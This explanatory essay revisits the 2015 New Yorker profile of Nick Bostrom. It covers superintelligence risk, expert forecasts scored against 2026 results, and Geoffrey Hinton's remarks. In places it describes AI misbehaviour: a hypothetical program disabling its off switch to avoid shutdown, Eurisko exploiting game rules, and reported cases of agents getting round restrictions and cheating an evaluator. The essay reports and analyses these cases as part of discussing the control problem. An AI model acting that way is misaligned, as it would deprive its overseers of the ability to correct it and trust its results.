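# "The Doomsday Invention": the 2015 New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, revisited

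## What did the 2015 profile report?

"The Doomsday Invention" is a long profile of the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom by the staff writer Raffi Khatchadourian, published in The New Yorker's issue of 23 November 2015. At the time, Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group he had founded at the University of Oxford ten years earlier. In 2014 he had published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a book about what might follow if people built a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Bostrom argued that such a machine could cause human extinction. Many prominent AI researchers found the idea implausible, and much of the profile covers that disagreement.

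*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) has three parts. "Omens" covers Bostrom's life and his thinking about extinction. "The Machines" is a history of AI from the 1955 Dartmouth proposal onwards, and includes the argument of *Superintelligence*. For "Mission Control", Khatchadourian sat in on a staff discussion at FHI about whether a continent-wide famine could set off political events that ended in extinction, in which case lesser catastrophes would deserve as much attention as extinction itself. He then went with Bostrom to a meeting on machine learning at the Royal Society in London. There, Demis Hassabis of Google's AI company DeepMind showed a program that had learned a driving game, and Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in the development of today's neural networks, told Bostrom why he continued his own research.

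### Bostrom's career to 2015

Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists studies in philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI at Gothenburg, philosophy and physics at Stockholm, and computational neuroscience in London, followed by a doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2000. In 1996 he found the online discussion group of the Californian Extropy Institute. Extropians were the libertarian wing of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits such as ageing and death through technology. They hoped superintelligence would help achieve this, and they talked about uploading minds into computers and colonising the universe.

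Bostrom soon helped to found a more academic body, the World Transhumanist Association. The profile's chronology puts this in 1997, but *Announcement* (Bostrom, 1998) gave the year as 1998 and the aim as making transhumanism a mainstream academic discipline. His dissertation dealt with the Doomsday Argument, which treats your place in the order of all human births as a random draw. If humanity had a very long future, you would be among the very first people, which is improbable, so the argument counts against a long future. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom's advisers respected him but rarely agreed with his conclusions.

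*Superintelligence* began as one chapter of a planned book on all the ways humanity might end, and grew until Bostrom moved it into its own file. It became a New York Times bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it, and the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit thought it important. Khatchadourian thought Bostrom had brought the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academic life, but he did not consider the book deeply original.

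### Extinction, runaway intelligence and control

All of this rests on the idea of existential risk. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classifies misfortunes by how many people they affect and how final they are. A life sentence is terminal for one person, a genocide for one people, and an existential risk for humanity, so the term covers a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential as well as extinction. Because a species can go extinct only once, nobody can estimate the probability from the historical record, and Bostrom has to argue from theory.

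One such argument starts from the lack of any sign of alien civilisations. According to the profile, our galaxy has some ten billion Earth-like planets, many of them far older than ours, and probes moving at one per cent of the speed of light could colonise all of it in twenty million years. Yet astronomers see nobody. Some step between dead matter and a spacefaring civilisation must therefore be extremely improbable, and Bostrom calls such a step a Great Filter. If it is behind us, we have been lucky, but if it is ahead, civilisations like ours generally perish, perhaps through a technology that nearly all of them discover. He therefore hoped that Mars would prove sterile, because life that had arisen there independently would show that the early steps are easy, which would make a later filter more likely. AI is an odd candidate for the filter, however, because a machine that destroyed its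 makers and then spread through the galaxy ought to be visible too.

The case against AI needs different premises. One came from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing. In the 1960s, Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, since that is intellectual work too. Its successor would be better still, and machine ability would rise quickly above the human level. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it stayed docile. Bostrom added that there might be little warning. Researchers could work for decades to match a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a village idiot, and find the step from there to a genius trivial, because the brains of a village idiot and a genius are almost identical.

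Khatchadourian wrote that nobody fully understood what intelligence is, or knew whether it has an upper limit or whether a program could gain it by rewriting its own code, without slowly learning from experience. He added that, as of 2015, no programmer had produced code that could substantially improve itself. But he thought the idea was coherent and impossible to disprove.

A very capable machine can be dangerous even if its goal is harmless. Suppose a program's only goal is to win a game, and it picks whatever action most raises its chance of winning. More computing power would let it examine more moves, and money buys computing power, so it would have reason to acquire both. If its operators might switch it off before the game ends, it would also have reason to disable the switch, even without malice or fear of death. Bostrom calls such intermediate aims "instrumental goals", and they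 serve almost any final goal.

The profile describes a small real case, a 1981 program called Eurisko. It taught itself a naval war game by playing ten thousand matches, then won a national tournament with thousands of tiny immobile ships, most of them expendable. The organisers changed the rules, but Eurisko won again the next year by sinking its own damaged ships. This isn't an example of a machine resisting its operators, but the program did win legitimately by using tactics that no decent admiral would have used.

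Bostrom feared that solving the control problem, which is how to ensure that a superintelligent machine does what people want, would take longer than building the machine. His book opens with a fable that makes the same point, in which some sparrows go looking for an owl's egg and put off working out how to tame an owl. His argument assumes that advanced machines will hold rigidly to a final goal. Bostrom thought this likely, but the profile doesn't demonstrate it.

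### The expected-value argument

Even a reader who finds all this improbable is supposed to care, because of a calculation. As Khatchadourian summarises it, Bostrom imagines trillions of digital minds thriving across the cosmos and gives that future a one-per-cent chance. On those terms even a minute cut in the risk of extinction, a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, would outweigh a billion people alive today a hundred billion times over. The figures come from Bostrom's 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", which starts from an estimate of 10⁵² future lives for a technologically mature civilisation. The multiplication runs as follows:

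- Expected future lives, at a one-per-cent chance: 10⁵² × 10⁻² = 10⁵⁰
- Cut in risk: 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰
- Value of the cut: 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives
- Value that Bostrom states: 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰ lives

The two results differ by a factor of ten billion. Readers on a web forum also noticed the discrepancy, and in *Help me understand this expected value calculation* they arrived at the same 10³⁰. Correcting the error strengthens Bostrom's conclusion. The magazine's version has a worse problem. It omits the figure of 10⁵² lives, on which the argument depends, and uses one trillion minds instead. The same calculation then gives 10¹² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰, or one ten-billionth of a life.

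Bostrom himself presented the main objection to this kind of reasoning in a 2009 dialogue, "Pascal's Mugging". A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with a fantastic reward. Pascal is almost sure that the man is lying. But the mugger can keep raising the reward until, even multiplied by a minute probability, it is worth more than the wallet, and a Pascal who maximises expected value has to hand it over. Most people think he should keep his money. If they are right, something is wrong with letting enormous stakes make up for negligible probabilities, and 10⁻²⁰ is certainly negligible. Nobody could measure a change in risk that small, or even tell whether a given action had raised or lowered the risk.

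The best reply is that concern about AI does not depend on such numbers. David McAllester, an AI researcher, told Khatchadourian that he was uncomfortable saying he was ninety-nine per cent certain of safety for fifty years. Doubt on that scale amounts to whole percentage points, and people buy insurance against smaller risks.

The 10⁵² figure can also be challenged because it assumes that humanity survives for an immense time. If the extinction risk stays at 20 per cent a century, humanity can expect to last about five centuries, and surviving this century adds only a few more. Bostrom would need the risk to fall almost to zero after that. He might answer that a well-controlled superintelligence would make it fall, but his argument would then depend on how likely such a machine is and whether anyone can control it, and AI researchers disagreed with him on both points.

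### The dispute as it stood

Researchers had already discussed the matter in February 2009, when a panel convened by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the hazards of genetic engineering in 1975. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and focusing on shorter-term problems, though it also wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave. Some panelists complained of a "perception of urgency". Khatchadourian traces that urgency largely to the transhumanists. The panel's chairs wrote of "non-experts" and gave the example of *The Singularity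 Is Near*, a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and a forthcoming film of the same name.

Six years later the mood had changed. The Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with existential risk, brought AI researchers together with Bostrom, Musk and others in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers admitted no media, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), so Khatchadourian's account rests on what participants told him. Bart Selman of Cornell, who had co-chaired the Asilomar panel, spoke in the same session as Bostrom. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman attributed the change mainly to machine perception: programs had begun to see and hear, so methods from decades of work on planning and reasoning now had input to work with. He added that the field had no consensus on what to do.

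An open letter followed on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, reports more than 70 first signatories, and thousands signed later. At least eight of the 25 Asilomar panelists signed, judging by the participants listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* and the prominent signatories named in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter calls for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence, so a panelist could have signed it while still thinking Bostrom quite wrong.

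Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, signed but told people that the fear of machine intelligence was a "Frankenstein complex". His reason, as quoted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), was that the dystopian picture "equates intelligence with autonomy", whereas a calculator does not start making calculations of its own. This objection targets the weak point in the argument about instrumental goals, which assumes a machine that pursues something. In the profile, Bostrom answers that intelligence and autonomy may not be separable. One might build an "oracle" that only answers yes or no, but a hard question could require it to plan and test hypotheses, and then "there might be agent-like processes within it." Both men were guessing. In 2016, Etzioni complained that Bostrom relied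 on opinion surveys for the arrival of human-level AI. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, replied that Bostrom's book owed its influence to its explanation of the risk, which Etzioni had not addressed.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that the matter was "really about religion" and refused to treat it as a technical debate. Lanier (2014) had made this case at length in *The Myth Of AI*, which compared the expected arrival of an all-powerful intelligence with the end of days, and the owners of the largest computers with a priesthood enriched by the unpaid work of people, such as translators, who made the software possible. Bostrom himself remarked to Khatchadourian that many religions picture heaven as merging with something greater, much as digital minds might merge. Lanier's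 comparison helps explain motives, but it cannot settle whether the danger is real. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook and an ally of Bostrom's, said that as far as he knew nobody had proved that the problems weren't real.

Lanier's better argument is that talk of AI is a way of avoiding a political task. If cheap drones were killing people at random, he argued, society would have to deal with the drones whether teenagers or an algorithm had sent them. The argument holds as long as the algorithm is no better than the teenagers at evading society's controls, but believers in superintelligence think it would be better.

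Other researchers complained that privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars were the more immediate problems. Bostrom was dismayed at first because he feared that such concerns would "swallow up" the long-term ones, but he granted that it might be useful to build bridges. At the Royal Society, an audience member told him that people could not control even computer worms and had better learn to work with AI. Bostrom replied that some people thought the problem was hopeless and others thought it would solve itself, and that both views were convenient excuses for not making an effort.

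### Khatchadourian's doubts and the first reactions

Khatchadourian himself is sceptical of Bostrom's ideas, mostly in asides. He calls the intelligence explosion "speculative", places the origins of Bostrom's ideas in a "half-crazy Internet ecosystem", and finds parts of *Superintelligence* too extravagant to take seriously, such as a passage about a machine with an IQ of 6,455. He suspects that transhumanist longing may help explain why Bostrom grants machines nearly divine powers. He comments that mind uploading might not be possible for centuries, "if at all". He is also sceptical of the dismissive experts, comparing their confidence to that of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 called hopes of atomic power "moonshine" a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

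The magazine ran the profile prominently in its annual Tech Issue. A project page by the design studio HunterGatherer, *The New Yorker*, describes the artwork as the magazine's first interactive illustration. Two early notices were friendly. NextDraft's newsletter item *Barbied Wire*, published on 16 November, led with Bostrom's warning, then covered a talking Barbie doll that recorded children's conversations. A day later, Conn (2015) "highly recommended" the article in *From The New Yorker*, on the Future of Life Institute's website. The recommendation was not independent, because Bostrom sat on the institute's science advisory board. Conn's summary mentions neither Lanier nor Etzioni.

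## How have the profile's forecasts held up?

Most forecasts in the profile are about the arrival of "A.I.", a term that neither Khatchadourian nor the people he interviewed defined. The article also uses the term for programs that already existed in 2015, so the forecasts must mean something more advanced. In some sentences "A.I." seems to mean a machine that reasons like a person, in others one that could do most people's jobs, and in others superintelligence. A forecast can be wrong under the first meaning and still be right under the last. In the table, "A.I." means human-level AI, a machine that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

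| Who | Forecast | Position in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Feigenbaum, Stanford | "A.I. is eons away" | Surveyed experts expect it within decades, and some forecasters in 2027 | Failing, though the event is still to come |
| Oren Etzioni, Allen Institute | Nobody responsible would predict anything remotely like A.I. in five to ten years | By 2025 a general program had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | Failed on a loose reading, held on a strict one |
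| Tomaso Poggio, MIT | Describing images needs at least twenty more years of research | Google announced a captioning program a month later | Failed |
| Richard Sutton, Canadian computer scientist | 25% chance by 2030, 10% chance of never | Four years remain | Open |
| Tom Mitchell, Carnegie Mellon | No obvious missing components | A few general methods account for most of the progress | Too vague to score, but right in direction |
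| Stuart Russell, textbook author | A.I. needs more breakthroughs, which can happen overnight | He gave no date | Too vague to score |
| Nick Bostrom | Economic demand will keep driving improvements | Two AI companies were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026 | Succeeded |
| Nick Bostrom | Arrival within the lifetime of people now alive is "not a ridiculous prospect" | Most forecasters agree | Succeeded, but he claimed little |

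Poggio's forecast about machines describing images failed most plainly. He gave it in an interview in October 2014, and in November Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio told Khatchadourian that the network only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw, though he allowed that human intelligence might be the same thing. That may be true, but he was defending a forecast about describing images by talking about understanding, which is much harder to check.

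Etzioni's ten years ended in 2025. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a 2026 paper on when AI overtakes experts, shows how far the field had come. In 2024 two specialised DeepMind systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with 28 of 42 points, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems needed days of computing. A year later Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard with 35 points, working in ordinary language within the time limit for human contestants. Etzioni could reply that he meant a machine able to do whatever a person can do, and no such machine existed in 2025, but his own phrase, "remotely like", set a low bar.

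Feigenbaum's "eons" reflected a habit of caution that academics had good reason to adopt. Funding for AI had collapsed several times after researchers promised too much, and they learned to avoid talking about the future. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, describes this history and reports that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI won't be able to do for a long time.

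Mitchell had said that AI is far away if the brain is a million separate evolved tricks, but that if intelligence rests on some twenty-three general mechanisms, researchers might find them all. Benjamin Todd's account of recent progress is closer to the second possibility. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which scores recent forecasts, he names four drivers of progress: training on large bodies of data, reinforcement learning (training by reward), giving models more computing time per answer, and software that lets them act as agents.

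Russell told AI researchers the story of Rutherford and Szilard to warn them against confident dismissals. The warning was sound, but the analogy fits less well because Szilard had one decisive idea on one walk. By Todd's account, forecasters of the past eighteen months mostly erred by expecting a trend that was already fast to slow down. Sutton's figures can't be tested yet, and even in 2031 they will be hard to fault, because a 25 per cent chance is consistent with the event happening or not happening.

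### The expert poll behind "2050"

Khatchadourian also reported a poll by Bostrom in which the median response gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2050. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the poll, which was conducted in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to say when the chance of "high-level machine intelligence" would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. They defined this as a machine able to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median answers were as follows.

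| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
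| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The magazine's figure of 2050 is the median for both the Greek researchers and the most cited authors, and the later end of the 2040 to 2050 range in the paper's abstract. The median of all replies is 2040. The magazine's figure is arguably the better one to quote, because 72 of the 170 replies came from conferences whose participants were committed to building general AI. Hinton's forecast of "No sooner than 2070", which he has since revised, matches the year by which the most cited authors thought the machine was 90 per cent likely to exist.

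The poll has obvious weaknesses. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences from which two of the four groups were drawn, and people who think the whole idea is confused may not have replied. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To check whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them for an answer, but only three replied, which is too few to tell. They presented the results as a measure of opinion, not as well-founded predictions.

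They also asked respondents which approaches would contribute most. 48 per cent chose cognitive science, compared with 40 per cent for artificial neural networks, 37 per cent for faster hardware and 36 per cent for large datasets. Today's models are roughly a combination of the last three.

### Later surveys, and the people who still expect a long wait

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys authors from the main AI conferences, got 2,778 replies in 2023, a response rate of 15 per cent. Its stricter definition required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for an even chance of this was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. It also warns that the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, so a date is of little use without the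 question that produced it.

The latest comparable survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from April and May 2026. Its definition requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039, and the median year for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, is 2047. Multiplying the experts' median probability of 80 per cent by the one-half chance implied by their median year gives only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

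The forecast year is the same as in the profile, but experts now expect AI to be more capable by then. The standard has risen from a typical worker in 2012 to an excellent one now, though the new definition leaves out manual work.

These forecasts may still underestimate the pace of progress. The median expert on the same panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours on the same measure.

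AI's progress in mathematics surprised people more. In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd adds that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, had reached 94 per cent by September.

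Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. This doesn't favor the shortest timelines, because people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about what the scores will lead to.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are at the early end: they all think that an automated researcher better than the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Bostrom now calls the birth of superintelligence "presumably not very far off". Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. His median for full automation is 2040, which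 would have been among the earlier forecasts in 2015. He doubts the feedback loop because, with a fixed stock of computers, better AI would have to keep finding much more efficient ways to use them, and he sees too little evidence that it would.

### Self-improving code and Hassabis's list

Khatchadourian's statement that no programmer had created code that could substantially improve itself needs revising. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 program that proposes and tests changes to itself, including changes that make it better at making further changes. It rewrites the software around a language model but not the model itself. The same paper points out that such results do not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration, and *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey of AI in science, finds no unrestricted autonomous self-improvement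 in current systems.

AI already helps people inside companies build the next AI, which is a less tidy kind of self-improvement. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. That is substantial, but it is an estimate for one company, and people are still part of the process. A single measurement of speed also can't show whether the gains will keep compounding, as Good's argument requires.

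Hassabis told the Royal Society that DeepMind's game-playing system failed hopelessly at tasks requiring long-range planning, knowledge of the world or the ability to defer rewards. The company was also working on transfer, which means applying lessons from one situation to another. Knowledge is the easiest of these to check, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading models now exceed PhD-level experts on a test of graduate-level science. Planning has also improved enormously, judging by software tasks of several hours and by proofs of open problems, where a long argument produces a result only at the end. The step from the Olympiad systems of 2024 to the general model of 2025 is a good example of transfer.

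Yet AI has not mastered all video games, which were DeepMind's own test in 2015. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the main online shop for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Presumably machines could do neither when he made the prediction.

### Bostrom's machine and the machines people built

Bostrom expected machine intelligences to be flexible in their tactics and rigid about their final goal, which was a poor guide to the first powerful systems. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing, then train it further by rewarding answers they prefer. They don't give it one goal to pursue forever. According to the profile, nobody had a coherent solution for creating a machine that respects the nuances of social cues and keeps to ethical norms at the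 expense of its goals. Today's models do both tolerably well in ordinary conversation, largely because human writing is full of social cues and norms.

His argument never depended on machines being ignorant of human norms, though, because a machine could understand what people want and still act otherwise. Pursuing a score on the task at hand may also be enough to produce the instrumental behaviour he described, without a lifelong goal. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got round restrictions and cheated an evaluator, and it endorses a scientific panel's view that stopping them offers no assurance about more capable systems.

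Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the standard method of training language models on human preferences and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues for continued worry in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow, and thinks no current approach is more likely than not to let people control it. Part of the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion, so people would be relying on AI to solve the control problem that Bostrom's fable of the sparrows and the owl describes.

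Erdil also disagreed with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters who expect superintelligence in 2027, about how reassuring it is that present models behave well. Their behaviour is real evidence, and none existed in 2015. But Bostrom's warning concerns systems that people can no longer correct, and present models haven't reached that point.

Bostrom also said that progress "might very well" raise no alarm until researchers were one step from superintelligence. It has not happened that way. Hundreds of millions of people used the intermediate systems and watched them improve. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that by September 2026 about two-thirds of respondents to an American poll saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes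 another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

Even so, the alarm came late. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that participants in its previous exercise had overestimated how much public attention AI would get in 2025.

Bostrom's claim that the step from village idiot to genius might be small has held up better than his prediction of silence before the alarm. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds that, where AI has overtaken experts, it has repeatedly gone from well below their level to at or above it in one to two years. His single ladder from mouse to genius is harder to defend, because AI's abilities are too uneven to place at one point on it. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that a top model read analogue clocks correctly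 only 50.1 per cent of the time, though models had surpassed the human baseline in competition mathematics.

### The arms race and DeepMind's two conditions

Khatchadourian's profile described large technology companies as locked in an "A.I. arms race", buying start-ups and hiring researchers faster than universities could replace them. Bostrom had predicted in a 1990s paper that people would probably build superintelligence even without a guarantee of safety, because business and government would find it irresistible. The race has continued. In September 2026 the heads of rival companies called for restraint, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* judged that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said agreement could be even harder to reach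 than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

DeepMind had tried to protect itself from such pressures. When Google bought it in 2014, DeepMind required that nobody ever use its work for espionage or defence, and that an ethics board supervise its research as A.I. came nearer. Anders Sandberg of FHI told Khatchadourian he was happy that DeepMind was among the most likely to succeed, because its people recognised that there were problems.

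The ban on defence work no longer holds in practice. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group to form Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, the company's main family of models. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the change. That December the US Defense Department made Gemini available to its staff.

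Little about the ethics board became public, and Google did not announce its members. The condition tied oversight to the approach of "A.I." but, like the forecasts, did not define the term, so nobody could say when the board's main work was supposed to begin.

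## What did Geoffrey Hinton mean by "too sweet", and what did he change his mind about?

Geoffrey Hinton gave the keynote lecture at the Royal Society meeting that Bostrom attended in 2015. He worked for Google at the time and had spent decades developing deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Late in the day, Khatchadourian found him talking to Bostrom in a crowd of researchers. Hinton said that he did not expect A.I. for decades, "no sooner than 2070," and then added, "I am in the camp that is hopeless."

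Hinton was probably borrowing the phrase from Bostrom, who had complained earlier that day about people who thought the problem hopeless. Bostrom asked whether Hinton meant that A.I. would not be a cause for good. "I think political systems will use it to terrorize people," Hinton replied. He believed that agencies like the US National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research.

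Hinton answered that he could give "the usual arguments", and added, "But the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." People who repeat the remark often add "to stop", which is not in the profile. The addition makes the research sound unstoppable, but Hinton was talking about his own reasons for doing it.

Khatchadourian asked Hinton whether people could control an A.I. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control his parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", but less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

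### Oppenheimer's sentence

Khatchadourian took "sweet" as an echo of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Hinton does not mention Oppenheimer in the profile, but the echo may well have been deliberate. In 2023 the New York Times reported that Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous.

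The original remark comes from the US Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's loyalty, after which the commission revoked his security clearance. Much of the questioning concerned the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, Oppenheimer and the other scientific advisers had recommended against a programme to build one. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints an exchange in which he confirmed that he had signed an annex saying that such a bomb "should never be produced". Early in 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam devised a workable design, and the United States tested it the following year.

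Oppenheimer was explaining this change when he made the remark. If something is "technically sweet", he said, "you go ahead and do it", and you argue about its use only after the work has succeeded. He said the same had happened with the atomic bomb. He also could not imagine the 1949 report having the same tone if its writers had known then what they learned by early 1951.

In context, Oppenheimer's remark is a worse precedent for Hinton than it looks in the profile. Oppenheimer had signed a statement that the hydrogen bomb should "never" be produced, but his opposition weakened once the physics became attractive. His words read more like a description of how scientists behave than a defence of it.

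### Curiosity and "the normal excuse"

Hinton answered Bostrom with a motive rather than a defence. He declined to give the usual arguments, presumably that AI will do a great deal of good and that others will build it anyway. A motive can explain why someone continues work that he expects to turn out badly, but it doesn't justify the work. His admission is honest but damaging. If AI was at least fifty-five years away, he could perhaps leave superintelligence to later generations, but he had just said that governments were already trying to abuse the technology.

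In 2023 Hinton gave the New York Times a different answer, quoted in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023): "I console myself with the normal excuse". The excuse was that if he had not done it, somebody else would have. Unlike curiosity, this is an argument about consequences, because if another researcher would have made the same discoveries at the same time, the world is no worse off because Hinton made them.

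Khatchadourian attributes the success of deep learning after 2010 to large datasets and cheap video-game processors rather than any profound theoretical breakthrough, so others might well have achieved it without Hinton. But Hinton had taken up neural networks as a graduate student in 1972, when few researchers believed in them, and had kept working on them for forty years. Without him, deep learning might have succeeded some years later. Anyone who thinks, as Bostrom did, that solving the control problem will take longer than building AI should want that delay.

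Everyone in a race can also use this excuse, and Hinton has since doubted a version of it himself. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, put to him the argument that the AI company Anthropic should carry on in case China gets there first. Hinton was not convinced, and asked whether you would join the company that worries more about safety or "just try and slow everything down anyway."

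Hinton has also complained that where AI will end up is not at the front of researchers' or companies' minds (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). He had thought about it himself in 2015, but continued his research.

### His departure from Google

On 1 May 2023 the New York Times published an interview in which Hinton announced that he had left Google, where he had worked since 2013. He said that a part of him now regretted his life's work. He worried about fake images and text, job losses and, in the longer term, machines that might threaten humanity. According to the newspaper, he no longer quoted Oppenheimer when people asked about the danger of his work.

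The article implied that he had left in order to criticise Google. Hinton corrected this the same day, saying he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. Another reason was his age, which Brown gives as 75 in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He had not signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, because he did not want to criticise companies in public until he had resigned. But he had spoken frankly in front of a reporter in 2015, so leaving Google cannot fully explain his new urgency.

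### Why he came to rate digital intelligence above the brain

Hinton had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the human brain. Two days after the New York Times article, he explained at a conference why he no longer did. The argument, which Brown reports and which needs a little filling in, runs like this:

1. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, which are the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons.
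2. Computers can copy these numbers exactly, so many machines can run the same network and get the same behaviour.
3. Each copy can learn from different data. The machines then combine the resulting changes to the numbers, and every copy gains from what all the others studied.
4. Brains cannot do this. No two have the same wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head, and people have to teach each other in words. Hinton gave the example of explaining quantum mechanics, which he called "a long, painful process".

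Sharing explains how machines could gather more knowledge than any one person, but it doesn't show that each machine learns well. Hinton's evidence for that was language models, which had far fewer connections than a brain yet, by his estimate, knew a thousand times as much as a person. This suggested to him that the brain might not have the better way of learning. He told the New York Times that what goes on in these systems may be "actually a lot better than what is going on in the brain".

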